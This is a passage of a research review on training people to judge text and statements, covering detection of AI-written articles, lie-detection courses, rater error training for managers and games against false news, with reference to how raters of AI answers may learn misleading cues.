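Players' most reliable reasons for calling a sentence machine-written were that it defied common sense, contradicted an earlier sentence or had nothing to do with the rest of the passage. For example, a recipe might say to mix in cream that wasn't in the list of ingredients. Players who gave these reasons averaged about 2.5 points a round, compared with 1.8 for those who cited grammar.

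In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested feedback without a guide or explanation. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants who saw the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and became more accurate as they went on. Those who saw their results only at the end were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve.

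Feedback also reduced, but did not eliminate, participants' reliance on readability, a misleading cue. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when they found the human text easier to read than the machine-written one, which suggests that they took readability as a sign of a human author. With feedback, the odds were 3.4 times as high.

The two groups were about equally confident on average. But people who got no feedback did worse than chance on the answers they were most sure of, while those who got feedback were usually right when they felt sure. This result is more encouraging than that of Clark and colleagues, whose workers gained more confidence than accuracy. Seventeen rounds of feedback may have shown people enough of their mistakes for them to learn when to trust their own judgment.

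Participants in all these studies practised on the same kinds of text they were tested on, so their gains don't show whether the cues they learned would work on text from a different model.

### Experienced users and disguised text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested people on different models. They hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o from the same headlines. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing called 56.7% of the machine articles machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The five who often used models for writing or editing recognised 92.7% of the machine articles and misjudged 3% to 4% of the human ones, for a d′ above 3.

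Nobody had trained these five or told them which verdicts were wrong. One had stood out in an initial test, and the researchers then found four more people with similar backgrounds, who did almost as well. Such people know which drafts they got from a model, so their daily work may have given them accurate feedback, as a "kind" learning environment does.

The five freelancers then judged four more batches of 60 articles, half of them written by humans. The machine-written articles in one batch came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another batch contained paraphrased GPT-4o articles, and a third contained articles by o1-Pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. For the last batch, the researchers paid the freelancers to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. Across all five batches,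 the majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

But two of the five did worse when the model changed, because they depended heavily on cues that worked for some models and failed for others. One relied more than the other freelancers on words that models overuse, and did not know which words Claude favoured. This freelancer's hit rate fell from 96.7% to 80% on Claude's batch, and the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. The other took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. o1-Pro often used both, so this freelancer caught only 16.7% of its articles and none of the disguised ones, after catching at least 86.7% in each earlier batch.

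The other three still recognised at least 90% of the machine articles in every batch, although one of them misjudged 23.3% of the human articles in the last batch. The five freelancers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, but they also noticed repetitive sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike and vaguely optimistic endings. The guidebook did not remove all of these habits from o1-Pro's writing. Because the freelancers looked for different things, most of them could still recognise an article when one person's favourite cue was missing.

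By this time, grammatical mistakes had become a sign of human rather than machine writing. The frequent users knew that people make more of these mistakes than models do, but the less experienced freelancers thought correct grammar pointed to a human author. Someone who still took ungrammatical text to be machine-written would have been wrong more often than right, like the invented rater when slips were more common in right answers.

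### Tests published in 2026

Recent studies mostly test ordinary readers on older models. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments and found no significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine text. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o. The comparison is weak because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. The reported numbers also conflict, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

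Accuracy in this study rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". If the pattern is real, a long shift could make workers suspicious of all text, even without training.

Professional knowledge does not seem to help people much in recognising AI-written text, since knowing a subject is different from knowing how models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In other studies it covers, professional coaches often could not tell whether AI had written a training plan, and surgeons could not tell whether it had written applicants' personal statements.

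*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, also concludes from earlier research that the ability to detect AI text depends on the reader. It does not establish how many of the accusations are correct. Nobody appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with models released in 2026, so it is unclear how many of the frequent users' cues still work.

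### Authorship and truth

Both people and models can write true or false articles, so Loth and colleagues asked participants to rate separately who had written a fragment and whether it was legitimate or fake. They point out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy, because their freelancers did not seem to use it much as a cue.

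Raters who judge AI answers already know that a model wrote all of them. Suppose that one of the frequent users took such a job and rejected every answer that looked machine-written. If right and wrong answers looked equally machine-written, she would reject about 93% of both at the group's average hit rate. Her d′ for truth would then be zero, even though her d′ for authorship would be above 3.

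Some cues can help raters judge both whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is wrong. A recipe that calls for cream but doesn't list it as an ingredient is faulty, and may well be machine-written. But a fondness for the word "testament", which the frequent users recognised as typical of AI, is no evidence that an article is wrong. After practice with feedback, the workers in the 2021 experiment gave more reasons about content. Since the researchers scored them only on authorship, we don't know whether they also got better at noticing false statements.

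## Training observers to recognise liars

The crowd workers who practised on machine-written text became slightly more accurate and much more confident. In an experiment on lie detection published in 1999, training also made observers more confident, but they were less accurate than untrained observers.

An observer who watches a suspect deny a staged burglary is in much the same position as a rater with an open-ended item. She can't check the facts, so she has to judge by what the suspect says and how he behaves. The researchers who staged the burglary know who did it, so they can check whether she is right.

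People without training are bad at recognising liars. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who had no training or special aids. On average, they judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If a hit is a lie that someone calls a lie, these averages give a d′ of about 0.2.

### A course that made observers worse

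In a 1999 experiment reported in *I'm Innocent!*, Kassin and Fong recruited 16 people to play suspects. Some committed a mock crime (a break-in, vandalism, shoplifting or a computer break-in), while others did something similar but innocent. An interrogator then questioned them on video, and all had an incentive to deny involvement. Forty observers watched the tapes and judged who was lying. Some had first received training in verbal and non-verbal cues to deception.

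The training came from the Reid technique, a method of questioning suspects that is popular in the United States. Its manual, *Criminal Interrogation and Confessions*, claims that liars avert their gaze, cover their mouths when they speak and shift their posture unnaturally. Research on lying has not found any of these signs reliable.

The observers were generally unable to tell liars from truthful suspects. Trained observers were less accurate than untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) estimated the loss of accuracy at 0.67 standard deviations, which would place the average trained observer below about three quarters of the untrained ones. The experiment was small, so this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.30).

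A supervisor who could see only the observers' explanations would probably have preferred the trained group. Trained observers have a list of cues to look for, and an innocent person under interrogation may well look away or fidget. Each cue an observer spots gives her another reason to cite and makes her more confident in her verdict, whether or not it is evidence of lying.

### More verdicts of "lying"

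Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, later showed the same interviews to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and compared them with 20 untrained and 20 trained students. Each investigator watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, after hearing that between a quarter and three quarters were lying. The investigators were more confident than the students but no better at telling liars from truthful suspects. People with more training and experience were more likely to say that a suspect was lying.

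In signal detection terms, the observers' criterion had shifted without a change in discrimination, as also happens with some training on false news. Meissner and Kassin found the same pattern when they reanalysed earlier research, but their review included only two studies of training and four of experience. The two groups of students in their own experiment may also be Kassin and Fong's observers, since the group sizes match an equal split of those 40 people. If so, the experiment adds new evidence about experience but not about training.

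Suspicion alone can't explain why Kassin and Fong's trained observers were less accurate, because an observer who accuses the guilty and the innocent equally often would be right about half the time. Either the cues led the trained observers to the wrong suspects, or the drop in accuracy was partly due to chance in a small sample.

It is also unclear whether the investigators had come to lean towards guilt or towards disbelief, because either leaning would lead them to judge that a suspect who denies a crime is lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated the two by using confessions. They paid prison inmates to record two confessions each, a true one to their own crime and an invented one to another inmate's crime. Sixty-one students and 57 investigators each judged ten of these confessions, half of them false.

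Investigators believed 64% of the true confessions and 67% of the false ones, while students believed 63% and 46%. If believing a true confession counts as a hit, d′ is about 0.4 for the students and slightly below zero for the investigators. The investigators had been too ready to disbelieve denials and were now too ready to believe confessions, so their bias was towards guilt rather than disbelief in general. They were also more confident than the students, at 7.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.2.

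Thirty-three of the investigators had special training in interviewing, interrogation or detecting deception. Kassin and colleagues found that these 33 tended to believe more of the false confessions than their untrained colleagues did, though the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Training was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the difference in belief.

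In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that exactly half the confessions were true. This corrected the investigators' criterion, so they stopped leaning towards guilt, but they became no better at telling true confessions from false ones and no less confident.

### Thirty experiments on training

Kassin and Fong's famous result is not typical. Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained and untrained people. On average, training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough for the average trained person to outscore about 63% of the untrained. The results ranged from a loss of 0.67, in Kassin and Fong's experiment, to a gain of 1.42.

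The average may be a little too high, because the effect was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones. James Driskell had found an average effect of 0.50 in an earlier meta-analysis of published studies alone. When Hauch and colleagues analysed 13 relevant studies that Driskell had left out, they found an average effect of only 0.08.

Poor training may explain some of the weak results. Matsumoto (2012) notes that most studies in another early meta-analysis trained people for less than an hour or taught behaviours with no proven link to lying. A later review of nine more studies, often with more precise methods, found much larger gains. Hauch and colleagues also found that longer training worked better. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while those of 21 to 60 minutes had an effect of 0.39 and longer ones 0.49. Practice on examples made no difference, which is surprising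 if practice is supposed to teach people to use a cue.

Only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy separately for lies and truths. In these, training improved recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and recognition of truths by a non-significant 0.06. Recognition of truths should have fallen if the courses had only made people more suspicious, so this result suggests that some courses made people better at telling lies from truths. But the average for truths combines three studies in which people became significantly worse at recognising them with six in which they became significantly better.

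Part of this spread comes from which signs the courses taught. Courses that taught signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged (−0.05). Those that taught signs of truthfulness raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 and accuracy on lies by 0.25. People may simply become more likely to give the verdict whose signs they have learned. Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jaume Masip and colleagues taught one group useless signs of lying and another group useless signs of truthfulness. Each group's verdicts shifted strongly in the direction of its training, regardless of whether the statements were true. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis did not report enough detail to show how much of their effect came from such a shift.

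### Real and bogus training

When trained people do better than untrained ones, it may be because taking any course made them watch more closely or think more critically, not because of the cues they learned. In 2005 the communication researcher Timothy Levine and colleagues published experiments that could separate these effects by comparing real training, no training and *bogus training*, a course in behaviours that are not signs of lying.

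People in both courses are told that they are learning to detect lies, and they watch the tapes with something to look for. If people with real training do better than people with bogus training, the content of the course must have helped, not just extra effort or attention. The comparison also partly rules out suspicion as the explanation, since training in false signs of lying can make people more suspicious too.

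In the first experiment, the group with bogus training was the most accurate of the three. The second experiment did not reproduce this result. The researchers then examined their tapes to see how the liars and truth-tellers actually behaved, and based the real training in the last experiment on what they found. This time the results matched their predictions. They concluded that the effects of training are generally small and vary greatly from one statement to another, and that real training is not much better than bogus training.

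Levine's last experiment had unusually large effects. Hauch and colleagues calculated that real training raised accuracy on lies by one standard deviation compared with no training, but bogus training also raised overall accuracy by 0.57 standard deviations. Across five studies of bogus training or false feedback, the average gain was 0.15 standard deviations, which was not significant, and only 0.03 without Levine's last experiment. Merely taking a course doesn't usually seem to help much, so extra attention is unlikely to explain most of the average gain from real training.

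Levine's last experiment also gave observers something close to the hypothetical rater's practice set. The researchers chose cues that separated lies from truths on particular tapes, then tested people on those tapes. They showed that people can use a valid cue when someone points it out, but the same cues might not help with other liars.

### What people say and how they behave

Courses on the content of statements worked better than courses on *demeanour* (a speaker's gestures, posture, face and tone of voice). The table gives the average gain in accuracy for each kind of course, in standard deviations, from the meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues.

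| What the course provided | Studies | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on verdicts only | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Cues from demeanour | 10 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Cues from content | 7 | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.84 |

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) describes two explanations for people's poor record at detecting lies. People may rely on the wrong cues, or liars and truth-tellers may behave too similarly for any cue to be of much use. A course can teach people better cues, but this won't help much if the differences in behaviour are too small.

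The differences in demeanour seem to be small. Hauch and colleagues review research finding that liars nod slightly less than truth-tellers, by 0.18 standard deviations, and move their hands and fingers less, by 0.38. Theories of lying disagree about the direction of such differences. If lying makes people nervous, they should move their heads more, but if they are trying to control how they look, they should move them less. Some courses taught people to look for more of a behaviour that, according to later meta-analyses, liars show less of, so they were teaching a cue with negative validity.

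We have better reason to expect liars and truth-tellers to differ in what they say. In 1967 the psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that accounts of real experiences differ in quality and quantity from invented ones. Someone who was at the scene can remember what people said and where they stood, while a liar has to invent these details and keep them consistent. Researchers turned this idea into a list of 19 criteria, including logical structure and the amount of detail. Truth-tellers also correct themselves more often without prompting and more readily admit forgetting something.

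However, the measured advantage of content cues varies. In one large meta-analysis, truth-tellers scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than liars on amount of detail and 0.42 higher on admitting gaps in memory, which is about the same size as the difference in hand movements. Other studies found differences of 0.43 to 1.46 for details of sights, sounds, places, times and feelings.

The confession study by Kassin and colleagues also suggests that observers do better when they focus on what people say. Students and investigators both judged confessions more accurately from audio than from video. Students were right 64% of the time with audio and 53% with video, and investigators 55% and 42%. The audio still carried tone of voice, but it left out gaze and posture, which police courses teach people to watch.

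The other experiment, by J. Pete Blair, tested training in the Reid technique on interviews from real theft cases. Hauch and colleagues report that people who learned both demeanour and content cues gained 1.26 standard deviations, while those who learned only demeanour cues lost 0.48. The Reid technique therefore produced both one of the largest gains in the meta-analysis and the largest loss. Hauch and colleagues suggest that the difference from Kassin and Fong's result may be due to the participants or to the use of real cases instead of mock crimes.

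The advantage of content courses may also come partly from a shift in the criterion people use to judge a statement true. Every course in the meta-analysis that aimed to recognise truths taught content cues, and such courses may make people readier to believe what they hear. In a commentary on research into deception cues, Levine argues more generally that the conclusions of the meta-analyses do not match the findings of the studies they combine, and that this casts doubt on using cues to detect lies at all.

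### A different kind of lie

It is hard to find an experiment that trains observers on one kind of lie and tests whether they improve at detecting another. Such an experiment would also have to show that people can detect the second kind at all.

A person who lies about an opinion has no crime to hide and no sequence of events to invent, so there may be fewer signs to detect. If observers trained on mock crimes did badly at spotting lies about opinions, the reason could be a lack of valid cues rather than a failure to transfer what they had learned.

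Hauch and colleagues found that training improved people's detection of lies by an average of 0.30 standard deviations for lies about attitudes, 0.40 for lies about events in the speaker's own life and 0.30 for lies about staged or observed events, with no significant difference between them. But these averages come from separate experiments, each with its own course and recordings, so they don't show whether any single course works for all three kinds of lie. Hauch and colleagues warn that some cues may be useful only in one domain, and recommend practice on different types of accounts from different contexts.

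### Learning cues from a trainer or from feedback

Most of these observers learned their cues from a trainer. A rater told only whether her verdict was right has to find the cues herself, which is much harder in lie detection. Feedback alone produced an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across four studies, or 0.06 if one unusually successful experiment is excluded. Hauch and colleagues explain that people in these studies learned whether a statement was a lie, but not which signs they should have noticed or how much weight to give them. Three other studies combined feedback with training in demeanour cues and found gains of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50.

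Raters would probably learn more from feedback alone than observers of liars would, because errors in checkable answers can be much easier to notice than the signs of a lie. Raters don't need a trainer to notice a cue as reliable as slips were in the invented practice set, but an observer could give hundreds of verdicts without noticing that liars nod slightly less.

Raters may therefore go wrong in a different way from people trained to spot lies. Kassin and Fong's observers learned cues that had little support from the start, and accurate feedback might have led them to drop some of those cues. Accurate feedback supported the invented rater's cue, so she has more reason to trust it when she moves on to answers where it no longer works.

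A rater whose guidelines list the typical mistakes of language models is closer to Kassin and Fong's observers, because someone else chose the cues she looks for. Advice to look at content instead of presentation would help her only if the content cues suit the source. Rich detail is a modest sign that a witness is telling the truth, because a lying witness would have to invent it under questioning. But a language model can supply names, dates and places as easily for an event that never happened as for one that did.

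## Training managers to avoid common rating errors

Trainers in staff appraisal gave managers a list of faults to look for in their own marks, much as police trainers gave observers a list of signs to look for in a suspect. Managers usually mark an employee on several separate qualities, such as planning, reliability and tact, and the marks can affect the employee's pay and promotion. *Rater error training* taught managers to recognise and avoid patterns in their marks that psychologists took as evidence of poor judgement.

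Most courses concentrated on leniency and halo. *Leniency* is a tendency to give marks that are too high, and *halo* is a tendency to give one person marks that are too alike across different qualities, as when a manager who likes an employee's tact also marks up her planning. The marks alone can't show that a manager has made either error, because the employee may deserve them. Researchers instead used rough indicators, such as a high average mark or a strong correlation between marks for different qualities, but they didn't agree on which to use. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three leading journals and found inconsistent definitions, measures and methods.

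### What the courses taught

*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes a simple early course from 1948, in which trainers defined halo and leniency and then told people to avoid them. Other early courses were similarly simple. In 1975 the psychologist Walter Borman lectured 90 managers on halo, showed them a set of marks that displayed it, and advised them not to cluster their own. According to *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983), such courses encouraged raters to spread each employee's marks and to bring their marks overall closer to a normal distribution, with most in the middle and few at either end.

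Gary Latham and colleagues developed a more thorough workshop in 1975. Participants watched videotapes of job candidates, rated the candidates, and received feedback on their tendency to make rating errors. They made fewer of these errors than people who had only discussed them, and the improvement was still present six months later. But the feedback addressed the pattern of their ratings, so someone could do well in the workshop without judging any candidate more accurately.

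Trainers assumed that ratings with fewer errors would be more accurate. John Bernardin, who helped develop such courses, acknowledged in 1978 that this was only an assumption. Stamoulis counts three published studies of error training before 1981 that measured accuracy.

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and in staff appraisal experts provide it. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), Borman videotaped people performing two jobs and had 14 expert judges rate them carefully. The experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, so he treated their average ratings as "true scores". In this line of research, the people on the tapes were actors whose scripts specified how well they should perform on each quality, which helps guard against mistakes the experts might share.

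### Less halo without more accuracy

Borman's 1975 lecture reduced halo but had no clear effect on accuracy. The test was weak because he took his true scores from the managers' own ratings before the lecture. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman ran a stronger test, using experts' ratings as the true scores. He randomly assigned 123 students to training or no training and to one of five rating forms, then had them rate videotaped performances in two jobs. Training reduced halo, more in one job than in the other, but did not improve accuracy.

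Bernardin and his colleague Pence predicted in 1980 that error training would make ratings worse. They argued that it teaches a *response set*, a habit of giving a certain pattern of marks whatever the person's performance. In their experiment, some undergraduates received error training. Others took a 45-minute course that discussed the qualities a job requires, with examples of good, average and poor performance, and a control group had no training. A separate sample of people supplied target marks, and Bernardin and Pence scored each student's inaccuracy as

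average of |student's mark − target mark|

The students with error training were less accurate than the untrained control group. Students who took the other course were more accurate than the error-trained students, but no more accurate than the control group. Stamoulis's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

Bernardin and a later co-author, Ronald Buckley, suspected that part of the effect came from students trying to please the experimenters, since the purpose of error training is obvious. If so, the effect might fade outside the laboratory, though managers may also want to please whoever sent them on the course.

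Later results are mixed, but none favours error training. Hedge and Kavanagh found in 1988 that it made university supervisors' marks correlate less with true scores. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training, which taught people what to look for in an employee's behaviour, improved accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those given accuracy training alone, so error training seems to have undone some of the benefit.

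The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Suppose experts rate three employees 5, 6 and 7 for planning, and a manager who has learned to avoid leniency rates them 3, 4 and 5. Her ratings correlate perfectly with the experts', although each is two points too low. Borman used a correlation, which cannot detect this loss of accuracy, whereas Bernardin and Pence's measure can. The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Pulakos used both kinds and found no effect of error training on either.

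If managers are too generous, a course that makes them stricter will bring their average mark closer to the truth, just as doubting every answer raises accuracy when most answers are wrong.

### A worker who is good at everything

In this invented example, a manager marks an employee on five qualities from 1 to 7. The employee is good at all of them.

| | Planning | Reliability | Tact | Writing | Initiative | Average distance from experts |
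|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Manager before training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Manager after training | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 |

Before the course, the manager's marks look like a clear case of halo and leniency, but only her mark for tact is wrong, by one point. After the course, she spreads her marks out more and lowers their average from 6 to 5. A trainer who measured halo and leniency would record an improvement on both, even though her marks are now six times as far from the experts' marks as they were before.

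Spreading the marks would help with some employees. Suppose the experts give a second employee 6, 3, 5, 2 and 4, and the manager gives him 4 for everything. Her marks differ from the experts' by 1.2 on average, and she could reduce that to zero by spreading them correctly. But if she gives him 3, 5, 4, 6 and 2, which has the same spread as the experts' marks, the average difference doubles to 2.4. She can't tell from the advice to avoid halo which marks to raise and which to lower.

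Many real employees probably resemble the first one. People who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. Employers also try to hire capable people, and some who do badly leave, so good workers may well outnumber bad ones. In that case, high, similar marks are partly correct. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* calls this "true halo" and concludes that researchers need to account for it.

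Pulakos cites an estimate by the psychologist William Cooper, based on four studies, that raters who showed more halo were slightly more accurate. Halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of error and measures of accuracy. Halo is therefore probably not a sign of good rating either. Error measures are almost useless for judging accuracy, and the meta-analysis advises against using them as a substitute for it.

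### Signs of a bad rating, not of a bad answer

These managers learned the surface signs of a bad rating, whereas the central hypothesis is about raters who learn the surface signs of a bad answer. A rater who looks for false citations at least has to examine the answer, while a manager who worries about halo examines her own marks. Pulakos suggests that error training may have drawn attention away from what employees did. Like the observers of liars, the managers learned their rule from a trainer rather than from feedback.

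Managers of AI raters could make a mistake similar to error training by telling raters that they approve too many answers, or by setting a target for rejections. Raters can then satisfy the manager just by being suspicious of every answer. Error training resembles this mistake more closely than it resembles feedback on checkable items, so it is not evidence that such feedback teaches bad cues.

Error training can also make raters sound more expert. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) describes an experiment in which eight surgeons assessed a video of someone tying a surgical knot. Those who had watched a video about rating errors made more specific comments, but their scores were no more consistent (0.71, compared with 0.80 for the untrained surgeons). The experiment could not have detected a small benefit, because it had so few surgeons and their scores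 were already consistent. A larger study, *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019), found that people with error training scored higher on a test about rating biases. But the group whose marks for an employee's main tasks were closest to the experts' had also learned about the job and practised observation.

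Some courses for medical examiners still include elements of error training. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* found these elements in some general induction programmes. The organisers either evaluated the programmes minimally or only asked participants for their opinions.

### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative that became known as *frame-of-reference training*. It teaches raters what good, average and poor performance look like in a particular job, so that they all apply the same standard.

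In their version, participants read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then read three short accounts of employees, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory, and give each quality a mark and justify it. The trainer reveals the correct marks, which come from earlier ratings by workers and supervisors, and explains the reason for each. The group then discusses where its marks differed from the correct ones and why. The manager in the example would learn from this training that the employee deserved a 6 for writing and what in the employee's work earned it, whereas in error training she learns that her marks are too alike.

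The evidence for frame-of-reference training is much better. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined 29 studies of four kinds of training. Error training reduced halo and leniency, but frame-of-reference training raised accuracy the most, by 0.83 standard deviations, enough to make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of 0.50, enough to make the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. Roch and colleagues suggest the estimates may differ because of the number and size of the studies and how researchers measured accuracy. The gain was larger on some measures than on others. Even the lower estimate exceeds the average gain of 0.33 from lie-detection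 courses.

Marks can become more accurate without showing less halo. In Hedge and Kavanagh's study, supervisors with frame-of-reference training became slightly more accurate, but their marks for different qualities also became more alike, which counts as getting worse by the standards of error training.

Some of frame-of-reference training's advantage over error training may come from how researchers ran the comparisons. Stamoulis notes that several studies gave only the frame-of-reference group practice and feedback, and that in one of them frame-of-reference training lasted 30 minutes and error training 15. He made the format of the courses as similar as possible and still found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. If the training works by correcting unusual standards, as Bernardin and Buckley propose, people who start with such standards should gain the most accuracy, but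 in his study they did not.

Rater training has had less success in medicine. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies of training for doctors who assess trainees, and only four reported a benefit. Another four studies covered technical skills, such as suturing, and none of those reported a benefit. Many of the 14 studies were small, and their quality was poor to moderate. In one of the successful studies, a four-day workshop on assessing how trainees deal with patients improved agreement between assessors for at least eight months.

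### From one job to another

No study of frame-of-reference training appears to have taught raters the standard for one job and then tested whether they became better at rating a different one. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, used videos of office work in both the training and the test. This gap hardly matters for ordinary appraisal, because a manager can learn the standard for the jobs she supervises, but it would matter a great deal for a rater who practises on items whose answers can be checked so that she can judge open-ended ones.

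*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) comes closest to testing transfer, but it varied the rating form instead of the job. Pulakos had 144 students watch videotapes of managers talking to a problem employee. Half the students then judged how effective each manager was, and the other half reported how often each manager did particular things. Within each half, some learned a standard for judging effectiveness, some learned to notice and count behaviours, and some had no relevant training. The trained students practised on two tapes with feedback, and Pulakos tested everyone on another six.

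Students who judged effectiveness were most accurate if they had learned the standard, and second most accurate if they had learned to count. Only training in counting helped students who reported frequencies. Those who had learned the standard did no better than the untrained, although they had practised on the test form with feedback and then watched other managers do the same job.

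## Teaching the public to spot false news, unreliable websites and scam emails

Frame-of-reference training can teach managers a precise standard because the trainer knows which job they will be rating. People who teach the public to recognise false news, unreliable websites or scam emails don't know what their students will come across, so their lessons have to work on unfamiliar material. Many teach a list of warning signs. A student who learns the list may get better at telling good material from bad, or may only become more suspicious of everything.

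### Games about false news

In the online game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news business and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The game teaches six misinformation techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. It takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. In *Harmony Square*, the player stirs up trouble in a peaceful community during an election campaign.

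The designers drew on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. According to the theory, people who meet a weakened form of a misleading argument and see how to refute it will better resist stronger forms later. The designers applied this idea to misleading techniques instead of particular claims, hoping that players of the games would recognise false stories they had never seen before.

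Each technique is an error cue, so it is useful only if it appears more often in false news than in true news. An accurate report on an epidemic may frighten its readers, and journalists sometimes uncover a real conspiracy. A player who rejects every story that is frightening or alleges a conspiracy will reject these true stories too.

To test the games, researchers usually ask people to rate the reliability of posts or headlines from 1 to 7, before and after playing. Players generally rate false items lower afterwards, and the early studies concluded that the games had made them better at spotting misinformation. But players who had become suspicious of all news would also rate false items lower. Some of the early papers left the ratings of true items out of the main analysis or did not report them.

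### Reanalysing the early results

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five of these papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. They counted accepting a true item as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm. Since people had rated items on a scale, the researchers could calculate both rates at every cut-off, first treating ratings of 2 or more as acceptance, then 3 or more, and so on.

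Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't assume that the evidence for true and false items follows normal curves of equal width.

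For the criterion, they used an index that runs from −1 to 1:

bias = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

H is the share of true items a person accepts, and F is the share of false items they accept. Someone who accepts 80% of true items and 20% of false ones scores 0. If they later accept 60% of true items and 10% of false ones, their score rises to 0.71 because they reject more of both.

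The table gives results for three experiments that had a comparison group. If people took several tests after the game, the table gives the average.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Comparison group, 102 people | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
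| Tetris, 60 players | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Tetris, 235 players | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

People who had played Tetris improved at telling true news from false about as much as people who had played the anti-misinformation games, but only the second group became much more suspicious. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham combined all the experiments, the AUC, which measures discrimination, had risen by 0.17 standard deviations in the game groups and 0.09 in the comparison groups, which was not a significant difference. Bias towards suspicion had risen by 0.57 and 0.16, which was a significant difference. Police investigators who judged suspects' denials showed a similar pattern.

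The reanalysis does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the games' advantage in discrimination.

### How suspicion can look like better judgement

In the original research, average ratings fell further for false items than for true ones. Suspicion alone can produce this pattern, even though it looks like better discrimination. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1.5 accepts 93% of true stories and 50% of false ones, then becomes stricter and, with the same d′, accepts 84% and 31%. Belief in false stories has fallen by 19 percentage points and belief in true ones by only 9, although the reader is no better at telling them apart.

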